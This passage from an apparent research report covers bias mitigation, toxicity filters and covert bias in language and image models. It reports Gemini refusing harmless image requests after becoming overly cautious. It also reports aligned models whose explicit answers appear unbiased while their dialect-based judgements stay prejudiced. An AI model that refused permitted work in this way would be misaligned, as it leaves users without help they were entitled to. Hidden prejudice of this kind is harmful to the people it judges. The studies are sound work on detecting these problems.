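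*shift in log-odds = log-odds of the event overall − log-odds of the event in the group*

The overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group shifts more. Suppose an illness affects 13.5% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is 10.7%, and moving the minority to that rate lowers its log-odds by 0.26. In the simulations, when the group with the higher rate was the majority, its log-odds fell by only 0.07.

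In the minority group, the share of ill people the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. About three quarters of the improvement in equality came from this increase, and a quarter from finding more cases in the other group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all six types of model tested, so it did not reveal the extra missed cases.

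In fraud detection, a lower score means less suspicion, so the same shift protects a minority with a high recorded fraud rate and exposes everyone else to more suspicion. Whether this is unfair depends on how accurate the records are. Reweighting would undo some of the error if Amsterdam's caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with migrants, but it would make the model less accurate for both groups if their findings were correct.

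### Reducing one gap does not always widen another

A bad model can be unfair by several measures, and a correction can improve more than one of them. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but the incompatibility theorem shows only that certain measures usually cannot all be equal across groups at once.

In the simulations with the higher-risk minority, reweighting cut the gap in selection rates from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the gap in missed cases from 10.3 to 2.1. For some pairs of measures, improving one worsens the other. In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives and widened the gap in false discovery rates. But no theorem implies that making a model fairer to migrants must make it less fair to parents. Engineers can look for a correction that avoids this trade-off, provided they measure the effect on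 parents.

### Spillover between traits in language models

Researchers can study spillover more systematically in language models by reducing a model's bias on one trait and then measuring its bias on several. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* did this with four techniques and ten small models, targeting race, religion, gender and profession in turn.

Two of the techniques subtract a concept from the model's internal activity. Researchers record the activity for pairs of phrases such as "he is" and "she is", find the main direction in which it differs, and remove that direction while the model processes text. The third edits some of the model's stored numbers, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid bias. In a model's training text, religion is associated with ethnicity, sex roles and jobs, so removing one concept can also disturb the others.

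The test offers the model a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one:

*score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50*

*L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers one of the relevant sentences to the irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. Only 20.6% of the 160 corrections significantly improved the score for the trait they targeted. Scores were significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements on other traits.

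More than two thirds of the measurements on other traits therefore showed no significant harm. A worse score also does not always mean more stereotyping. For example, if *L* is 90 and *S* is 60, the score is 72. If a correction removes the stereotyping completely but lowers *L* to 70, the score falls to 70. Some of the measured harm is therefore a loss of competence. The smallest models generally lost the most, so the results may overstate the damage to today's much larger models.

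Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found a larger side effect in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to match occupations with a race, a gender or a level of education. They then used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features, and switched off 100 features in each layer. Two of their methods for choosing the features had nearly opposite effects.

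| Features switched off | Gender bias | Race bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the most influence on the answer | −9.7% | −9.4% | +75.5% |
| Those most closely correlated with the category | −4% | +3% | −31% |

The 75.5% figure is easy to misread because Shan and Mueller measured education differently from race and gender. They compared the model's answers with US labour statistics for education, but with an even split for race and gender. After the first intervention, the model gave "Bachelor's degree" for too many occupations, and gave it every time for teachers. This made the model less accurate about qualifications, but not more prejudiced against people with little education.

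Switching off the features that the model used to link names with races moved bias more clearly. The model's answers about race became more even for engineers and developers but less even for janitors and carpenters. An average over all occupations would hide the second effect.

### Parity for each trait, but not for their combinations

Correcting for sex and nationality separately can harm groups defined by a combination of the two. In this example, each of the four groups has 100 applicants, and the table shows how many a model wrongly flags in each group.

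| Group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 10 | 10 |
| Dutch women | 20 | 30 |
| Migrant men | 20 | 30 |
| Migrant women | 30 | 10 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 15% of men and 25% of women, and 15% of Dutch applicants and 25% of migrants. Afterwards, it wrongly flags 20% of each group. Separate audits by sex and nationality would show equal rates, even though Dutch women and migrant men are wrongly flagged more often than before, and three times as often as Dutch men and migrant women.

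Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned the city that the reweighted model could still discriminate against migrant women, and that if the city fixed this, the model might still discriminate against migrant women in particular postcodes. Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so the pilot would have had fewer than two applicants for each on average. A city has to decide in advance which combinations matter most, and it will miss problems in the rest.

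Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, used US census records to train models, with a high income as the favourable outcome. They corrected the models for sex bias until the impact ratio was about 0.9 overall, but among people under 26 it stayed below 0.5 for nearly every method. The overall figure hid this unfairness, which the corrections seem to have failed to remove rather than created.

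### The same fairness score, but different people

Two corrections can have the same effect on every group but change decisions about different individuals. Krco and colleagues developed a set of tests called FRAME to examine these differences. The tests show how many decisions a correction changes and in which direction, what happens to selection rates, who is affected, and which subgroups still face unfairness.

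One study applied several common bias-mitigation methods to five datasets, aiming for similar accuracy and fairness across methods. Among people whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed under all of them. For one credit dataset, the figure was below 2%.

This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because some methods changed far more decisions than others. In the credit data, one method changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18.4%. Even if the second had changed every decision that the first did, the overlap could not have been much above 2%. The methods also differed in accuracy, which ranged from 77% to 83% on the census records.

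Krco and colleagues found a better sign of arbitrariness when they trained the same method ten times. The table gives results for the census records with demographic parity as the goal.

| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing uncertain decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Setting a separate threshold for each group | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Training the model to hide a person's sex | 11.6% | 4.2% |
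| Transforming the training data | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| The "reductions" approach | 18.9% | 0.1% |

With the last three methods, whether a correction affected someone depended largely on the training run. The experiment does not show how much of this arbitrariness the corrections added, because retraining can also change uncorrected models. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, a 2024 paper by Long and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect an increase by showing that fairness constraints can make equally good models disagree more.

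Some methods also make random decisions on purpose. The reductions approach produces a set of models and picks among them at random. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising both recall and false positive rates can also require a coin toss. Suppose a bank needs 80% recall and a 35% false positive rate in group A to match group B. A strict threshold gives 70% and 20%, and a lenient one gives 90% and 50%. If the bank tosses a coin for everyone who scores between the two thresholds, it gets 80% and 35% on average, but two applicants with identical files can get different answers.

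*Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation* (Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven methods tested harmed some people solely because of mitigation, but the evidence does not establish this. The study compared each corrected model's decisions with the true outcomes, not with the uncorrected model's decisions. It counted people as harmed if the corrected model wrongly rejected them, but the original model may have wrongly rejected many of them too.

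### Is arbitrariness unfair in itself?

A correction may lead an employer to reject one applicant rather than another with a similar file only because the engineers happened to use a particular training run. The rejected applicant can reasonably ask why, and the employer has no good reason to give. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that such decisions are hard to justify on their merits and that the individual bears the consequences. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adds that arbitrariness is more serious when people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. Someone refused by one bank can try another, but a welfare applicant in Amsterdam can apply only to the city.

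On the other hand, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary for people close to it, and most of the methods in the FRAME study mainly changed decisions the original model was unsure about. People also accept lotteries as fair when there are too few places for candidates with equally strong claims. A coin toss between two applicants with the same score treats them equally and doesn't favour friends or the better connected.

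This defence applies only to fair lotteries, which are open and give a chance to people with equal claims. Applicants do not know that a training run has decided their case, and in the bank's coin toss, someone just below the strict threshold has the same chance as a weaker applicant just above the lenient one. Arbitrariness therefore seems unfair mainly when it is hidden, when it overrides a real difference between people, or when the same people have no other chance.

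It is also unclear how much arbitrariness affects people in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models that predict reoffending with similar accuracy agreed about individuals far more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. A person who makes the final decision may also overrule the model, and most research has not tested whether differences between models change the outcome.

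### Ways to make corrections less arbitrary

Some methods, such as reversing uncertain decisions, change the same decisions every time, but they can do harm in other ways. On the census records, the uncorrected model gave the favourable outcome to 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. Reversing uncertain decisions levelled down, lowering the men's rate to 9.3% and leaving the women's at 8.8%. Transforming the training data gave the favourable outcome to about 17% of men and 18% of women, with similar accuracy, but it affected different people in each run.

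Another option is to train many models and combine their predictions, so that no one's outcome depends on a single training run. *Systemizing Multiplicity* reports that this can often reduce arbitrariness without making the results less fair. The method takes more computing power, and people near the threshold may still get a different answer if the engineers train a new set of models.

Decision-makers can also give each person the benefit of the doubt. The study of reoffending found that assigning each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the similarly accurate models dealt with the arbitrariness effectively. This approach suits decisions where the main concern is a wrong accusation, as in welfare investigations. However, it misses more real cases, and it cannot work where places are limited, because an employer with ten jobs cannot hire everyone favoured by at least one model.

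Krco and colleagues suggest that developers choose openly whose outcomes to change first, using criteria set by users or society. A bank that wants to approve more women could start with those closest to the approval threshold, or with those who have the sparsest records through no fault of their own. Rejected applicants might still disagree with the rule, but they would know what it was and could challenge it.

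## Language models that hide bias or lose minority speech

Some of the text that language models learn from is racist or sexist. Developers try to keep that prejudice out of a model's answers, mainly by filtering abusive text out of training data and conversations and by using alignment training to discourage biased answers.

A filter can remove the speech of the groups that developers wanted to protect. Alignment training can stop a model from making prejudiced statements without stopping it from making prejudiced decisions, which makes the prejudice harder to find.

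### How filters mistake ordinary speech for abuse

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. If the list includes "queer", the filter blocks insults but also "We fought hard for queer rights". Many slurs cause this problem because members of the groups they target have reclaimed them as terms of pride or affection.

A toxicity classifier learns to recognise abuse from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. But people who write hateful posts often name the group they hate, so the classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in one collection of posts had been labelled as hate speech by annotators. A classifier that relied only on such words would put the chance of hate at 85% for any sentence that contained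 one, even a friendly one.

The labels used to train toxicity classifiers can also be wrong. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that is common among Black Americans, were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. According to a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in this dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. The result for self-identified users matters because researchers usually infer dialect from wording. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, estimated dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets.

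When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would therefore wrongly flag more Black users' posts and miss more abuse aimed at them. The annotators' own race made no difference to how they rated the dialect.

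Drag queens face a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade friendly mock insults to cope with hostility, and the service scored the insults without that context.

### Filtering what a model learns from

Filtering speech out of training data can affect everything a model later writes. C4 is a large collection of web text for training language models. To remove offensive content, its creators dropped every document that contained a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that the list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex" as well as slurs that some groups have reclaimed.

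A blocklist does little harm when a search engine uses it to suggest a different word, but C4 removed the whole document if it contained a listed word. This rule would exclude a page of sexual-health advice, or a long conversation in which a Black speaker used a reclaimed slur once. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

Developers can also "detoxify" a model after its initial training, using labelled examples of abuse to steer it away from abusive language. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave models prompts that were written in different dialects or mentioned different groups, then had software and human judges rate the output. Detoxification made the models less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues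 traced the failures to misleading correlations in the toxicity data, such as the one between dialect and abuse. Because they compared models with and without detoxification, their results are evidence that it caused the harm.

These results come from 2021 and earlier, and developers have since changed both their models and their filters.

### How current moderation systems perform

Many websites buy moderation services from large technology companies. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of these services. The table shows results for two collections of posts, each half hateful and half harmless. The hate in the first is mostly veiled, meaning it belittles a group without slurs or open insults, while the hate in the second is mostly open.

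| Service | Veiled hate: harmless posts flagged | Veiled hate: hateful posts missed | Open hate: harmless posts flagged | Open hate: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective (also from Google's parent company) | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

Every service missed at least about a third of the veiled hate and wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in the other collection. Systems that rely heavily on individual words would be expected to make both kinds of error. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

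Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity words by replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority in neutral sentences. Most replacements raised the hate score. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but words for Asian and Latino people made little difference or lowered it.

The researchers also read a sample of the wrongly flagged posts. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% to 27% of the errors, depending on the service, and dialect for 1% to 7%. This suggests that identity words are now the bigger problem, although dialect's share depends on how much dialect the collections contain.

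Newer systems built on language models do better in some respects. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences deliberately resembled hate, for example by quoting an insult in order to condemn it. These are the results for English:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Veiled hate missed |
|---|---|---|
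| Word list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% |

The last three are "guard" models, which screen what people ask chatbots. The larger Qwen3Guard makes fewer errors of both kinds than the word list and the classifier. PolyGuard catches almost all veiled hate, but it flags more harmless sentences than the word list does.

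The improvement did not extend to every language. In English, the two larger guard models had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87 for ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones. Native speakers who labelled the same sentences reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the guard models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. More capable models widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

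These tests overstate how often the systems would fail on everyday posts, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult. The guard models were also tested on a task they weren't designed for. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds moderation systems, though they tested no commercial product.

### Can developers repair a filter?

Some of this harm is avoidable. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while relying less on signs of African American English. Its false positive rate for the dialect fell substantially, and it detected hate speech almost as well as before.

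Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a filter less sensitive for a particular dialect would give its speakers less protection from abuse written in that dialect. But if a filter has little data for a language, making it more sensitive in that language will silence more ordinary speech.

A better approach is to give the classifier more examples of harmless use. In a 2021 test, four systems all classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of sentences with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs. If so, developers need examples from people who know how each community speaks.

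Having no filter can be far worse than having a biased one. An assessment Facebook commissioned concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. A minority facing such threats may still be better off with a filter that removes some of its posts.

### Why unbiased statements can coexist with biased judgements

Filters always miss some stereotypes in the training text, so a model still learns them. Alignment training is supposed to deal with these. Human raters give openly racist answers low ratings, so the model learns to avoid them.

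Raters can only mark down prejudice that they notice. If a model recommends a less prestigious job for someone who writes in African American English, the answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer for a similar person who writes differently. This leads to covert bias, which affects a model's associations or decisions even though its explicit statements are unbiased.

### Judging people by their dialect

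Linguists have long studied covert prejudice with the "matched guise" technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy" and its translation "I am so happy".

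The researchers inserted each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" was more probable after the dialect version, the model associated the dialect with laziness. The prompts never mentioned race. In a second, more realistic test, they used unrelated tweets in each dialect and found similar results.

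When prompts named African Americans openly, the adjectives that GPT-4 most strongly favoured were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Comparisons with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors showed that non-standard language alone could not explain the pattern.

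Hofmann and colleagues write that these associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers have recorded in people since 1933. The two aren't directly comparable, because the earlier studies asked people openly for their opinions, and people's covert associations may be more negative than the opinions they are willing to give.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7%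 of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court decides cases this way, but the comparison shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human ratings, to see what alignment training had done. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

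| Adjectives applied to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more positive, while the covert ones did not change significantly. The gap between them more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08. In this comparison, alignment training did not remove covert bias, but did not clearly increase it either. The harm is that an auditor who only asked the model about African Americans would wrongly think the problem had gone.

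### Testing associations between words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast across many other stereotypes. They first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question didn't establish which of two people was at fault, for example, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information.

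They then adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories. A prompt gives the model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks it to write one of them next to each word on a list. The score is:

*bias = share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype + share of the "boy" words that fit it − 1*

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every choice followed the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them in science, engineering or maths. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

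Bai and colleagues gave eight alignment-trained models a word test covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. The models never refused the word test, though they refused about a fifth of related questions about decisions. Apparently, a list of words did not resemble the requests they had been trained to avoid.

### When a model reads "black" as a colour

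Neither study shows exactly how alignment training affects covert bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) could examine this more directly because Meta publishes versions of its Llama 3 models from before and after alignment that share the same initial training.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched pairs. In an explicit prompt, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In an implicit prompt, they asked the model to match the words itself. Other prompts used negative and positive traits, or words for guilt and innocence. An unbiased model would almost never agree with the explicit stereotypes, and it would match "black" with the negative word half the time.

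| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the explicit stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matched "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated one kind of bias but greatly increased the other. Unlike the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, this suggests that alignment training can create bias as well as conceal it.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside a smaller version of the model. They recorded its internal activity as it processed "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts, then inserted that activity into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activity from the aligned model shifted the answer towards "color", while activity from the unaligned model favoured neither answer strongly. When the prompts contained typically Black or white names instead, the aligned model's activity clearly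 favoured race.

Their explanation is that alignment training teaches a model to be careful when a prompt is about race, but also makes it less likely to interpret an ambiguous prompt as being about race. The safeguards then don't activate, and the model relies on associations from its training text.

If this is correct, strengthening the model's representation of race should reduce the bias. The researchers tested this by inserting activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" while the model processed the implicit prompts. Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also retrained parts of the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race. Retraining worked best in the early layers, which process the input first.

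| Llama 3 8B, aligned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Failed to give a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| Early layers retrained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Late layers retrained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 17.4% |

Both kinds of bias fell, and early-layer retraining brought the implicit matches fairly close to an even split. Most corrections for bias try to remove a concept from a model, as in the experiments that switched off features linked to race, but this one worked by strengthening the concept.

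The original result may not show racial bias. If the model interprets "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the colour's links with night, mourning or villainy. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. But when they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model paired the negative word with the Black name only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. Bai and colleagues also found weaker bias for African names than for the word "black".

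A person with a typically Black name may therefore face less bias from such a model than the 91.4% figure suggests. The dialect study is harder to dismiss because its results do not depend on a word with two meanings. In both studies, the models showed the most prejudice when nothing in the prompt clearly signalled race.

### Do word associations predict harmful decisions?

A biased word list matters mainly if the same model also treats people unfairly. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking the model to choose between two people. In one scenario, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, even though it rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people.

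An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), measured how closely GPT-4's associations matched its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 discriminated in half its decisions, a model with a score of 1 would do so in about 73%.

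This evidence is weaker than it seems because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list may have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers also designed the decision tasks to match the stereotypes in the word test. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to show stronger biased associations but did not tend to make more biased decisions.

GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. An employer who uses it to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who uses it to check whether each applicant meets a fixed standard.

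Bai and colleagues call the word test a first indicator of a problem and acknowledge that its predictive value is disputed, as it is for the human version. A lender would learn more by testing a model on loan applications, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they changed only the neighbourhood in mortgage files.

### Whether newer models repeat the findings

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning, before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had previously produced consistent bias and ran each test 50 times.

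| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all four still showed substantial bias. Reasoning reduced it by about 70% in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but had almost no effect in the other two. The OpenAI result compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference. The result for Anthropic's Claude is more convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

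Reasoning helped most with stereotypes about race and guilt, and hardly helped with those about skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words such as "dark", "light" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people. This fits the explanation in *Aligned but Blind* that a model's safeguards work only when it detects a sensitive subject.

A lower score could also mean that a model has become better at this test. Apsel and Jones say researchers still need to find out how such scores relate to real outcomes. The dialect findings need repeating too, since the newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

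### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Alignment training can also teach a model to deny real differences between groups. Men in the United States have to register for a possible military draft and women don't, so a model that gives both the same advice about registering is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggesting the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

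They call the ability to recognise meaningful differences between groups "difference awareness", and they built a test of it with eight parts and 16,000 questions. Four parts deal with facts, including law, religion, employment and asylum. One question asks which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The shop could forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

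The other four parts depend on value judgments, such as whether an insult harms one group more than another, or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. People can reasonably reject the answers scored as correct, so Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the parts they consider relevant and not to average the results. Even the factual answers can go out of date, since the legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024.

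In each part, the groups should be treated differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. The main score is:

*difference awareness = questions where the model picks the correct group ÷ questions where the groups differ*

Random guessing would score about one third, because each question has three possible answers. A model that always answered that the groups were the same would score zero, but it would get every question right in the half where the groups should be treated alike, so the test needs both halves. A second score measures whether a model differentiates between groups only when it should.

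Most earlier tests could not detect this problem. Of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 gave models higher scores for treating groups identically. A developer who trained a model to do well on those tests could make it worse at law or medicine while its test scores rose.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that greater general ability did not ensure difference awareness, and that common methods of reducing bias could weaken difference awareness. For example, telling a model to avoid bias before it answers can change a correct answer that distinguishes between groups into an incorrect one that treats them alike.

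*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that language models can recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what is fair at the same time. In its method, the model first works out which differences matter and then makes the decision. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision directly. A lawyer or doctor who uses a chatbot could therefore ask whether the law or the evidence distinguishes between groups before asking what to do.

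## Overcorrection in generated images and hiring decisions

A model that gives men and women the same advice about the military draft applies a sensible general rule in the wrong place. Some corrections go further and create an error or a preference in the opposite direction, which is overcorrection. It can happen when developers push a model towards diversity, or away from a stereotype, by about the same amount everywhere, although the original bias varies with the context:

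*bias after correction = bias in this context − strength of the correction*

Suppose a hiring model favours white applicants over Black applicants by five percentage points for sales jobs and by one point for nursing jobs. A five-point correction removes the bias in sales but makes the model favour Black applicants by four points in nursing. Image generators can fail similarly. An instruction to vary people's sex and race improves pictures of surgeons if the model would otherwise draw only white men, but it falsifies a picture of the men who signed the US Declaration of Independence. Real corrections don't have one fixed strength, so the hiring arithmetic is only a rough guide to why a correction can work on average and still fail in particular cases.

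### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024 and switched off images of people about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tried to avoid the known faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide. Someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people.

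Gemini then produced historically false images, including what the journalist Emma Roth described as racially diverse Nazis. It also refused some harmless requests. CBS News' *Google relaunches Gemini AI tool that lets users create images of people* reported concerns that the tool could not reliably depict white people, and the episode became a political controversy.

Raghavan named two causes. The model produced false images because its tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those about a particular historical setting or for "a white veterinarian with a dog". It also refused some innocuous prompts because it had become far more cautious over time than Google intended and treated them as sensitive.

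Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning involved retraining the model, rewriting users' prompts or both. He also gave no figures for how often Gemini failed or how narrow a range of people it would have drawn without the tuning. The episode is therefore good evidence that a diversity measure can cause errors, but it can't show whether Gemini's images were worse overall than an uncorrected model's.

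Gemini began generating images of people again in late August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better sets of test prompts, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The new version still did not generate images of children or photorealistic images of identifiable people.

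### What a blanket request for diversity does to history

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues measured this kind of error in image generators other than Gemini, which they could not include because Google had switched off its images of people. They listed 756 groups of people who took part in real historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and recorded which races or sexes each group included. They then asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the freely available Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups".

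The table gives results on race for DALL-E 3. The software that checked the images sorted faces into seven racial groups.

| Prompt | Racial groups correctly included or left out | Average number of groups too many |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Request for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same request, plus historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The added phrase made the images more diverse but less accurate. In a sense, DALL-E 3 only followed the prompt. A company that added such a phrase to every request without the user's knowledge would be at fault.

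The last row shows that developers can avoid much of the damage. In that version, a language model looked up on Wikipedia who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. Accuracy rose above its original level, even though the prompt still included the request for diversity. The percentages are approximate because software guessed people's race from their faces and because human checkers found that about 7% of the historical labels they examined were wrong.

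DALL-E 3 drew too many racial groups even without the added phrase, possibly because OpenAI was already altering prompts. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed such changes when they asked for pictures of people in various jobs. DALL-E's images skewed towards women, and one set of data scientists was entirely female, while images from two versions of Stable Diffusion skewed towards men. Hammad and Sowah suggest that the altered prompts could explain the skew towards women, but they did not test this.

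Other methods share this weakness with prompt rewriting. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) reports that methods that retrain an image model, or steer it during image generation, reduce bias in pictures of professions. But they also tend to add diversity when the request already implies a specific trait, such as the sex of the person in a picture of a pope.

### Testing models with paired résumés

No historical record shows whom a company should interview, so researchers detect overcorrection in hiring with the paired-résumé test, which economists developed to study human employers. The researcher makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in a name associated with a race or sex, and compares the responses. In a well-known experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

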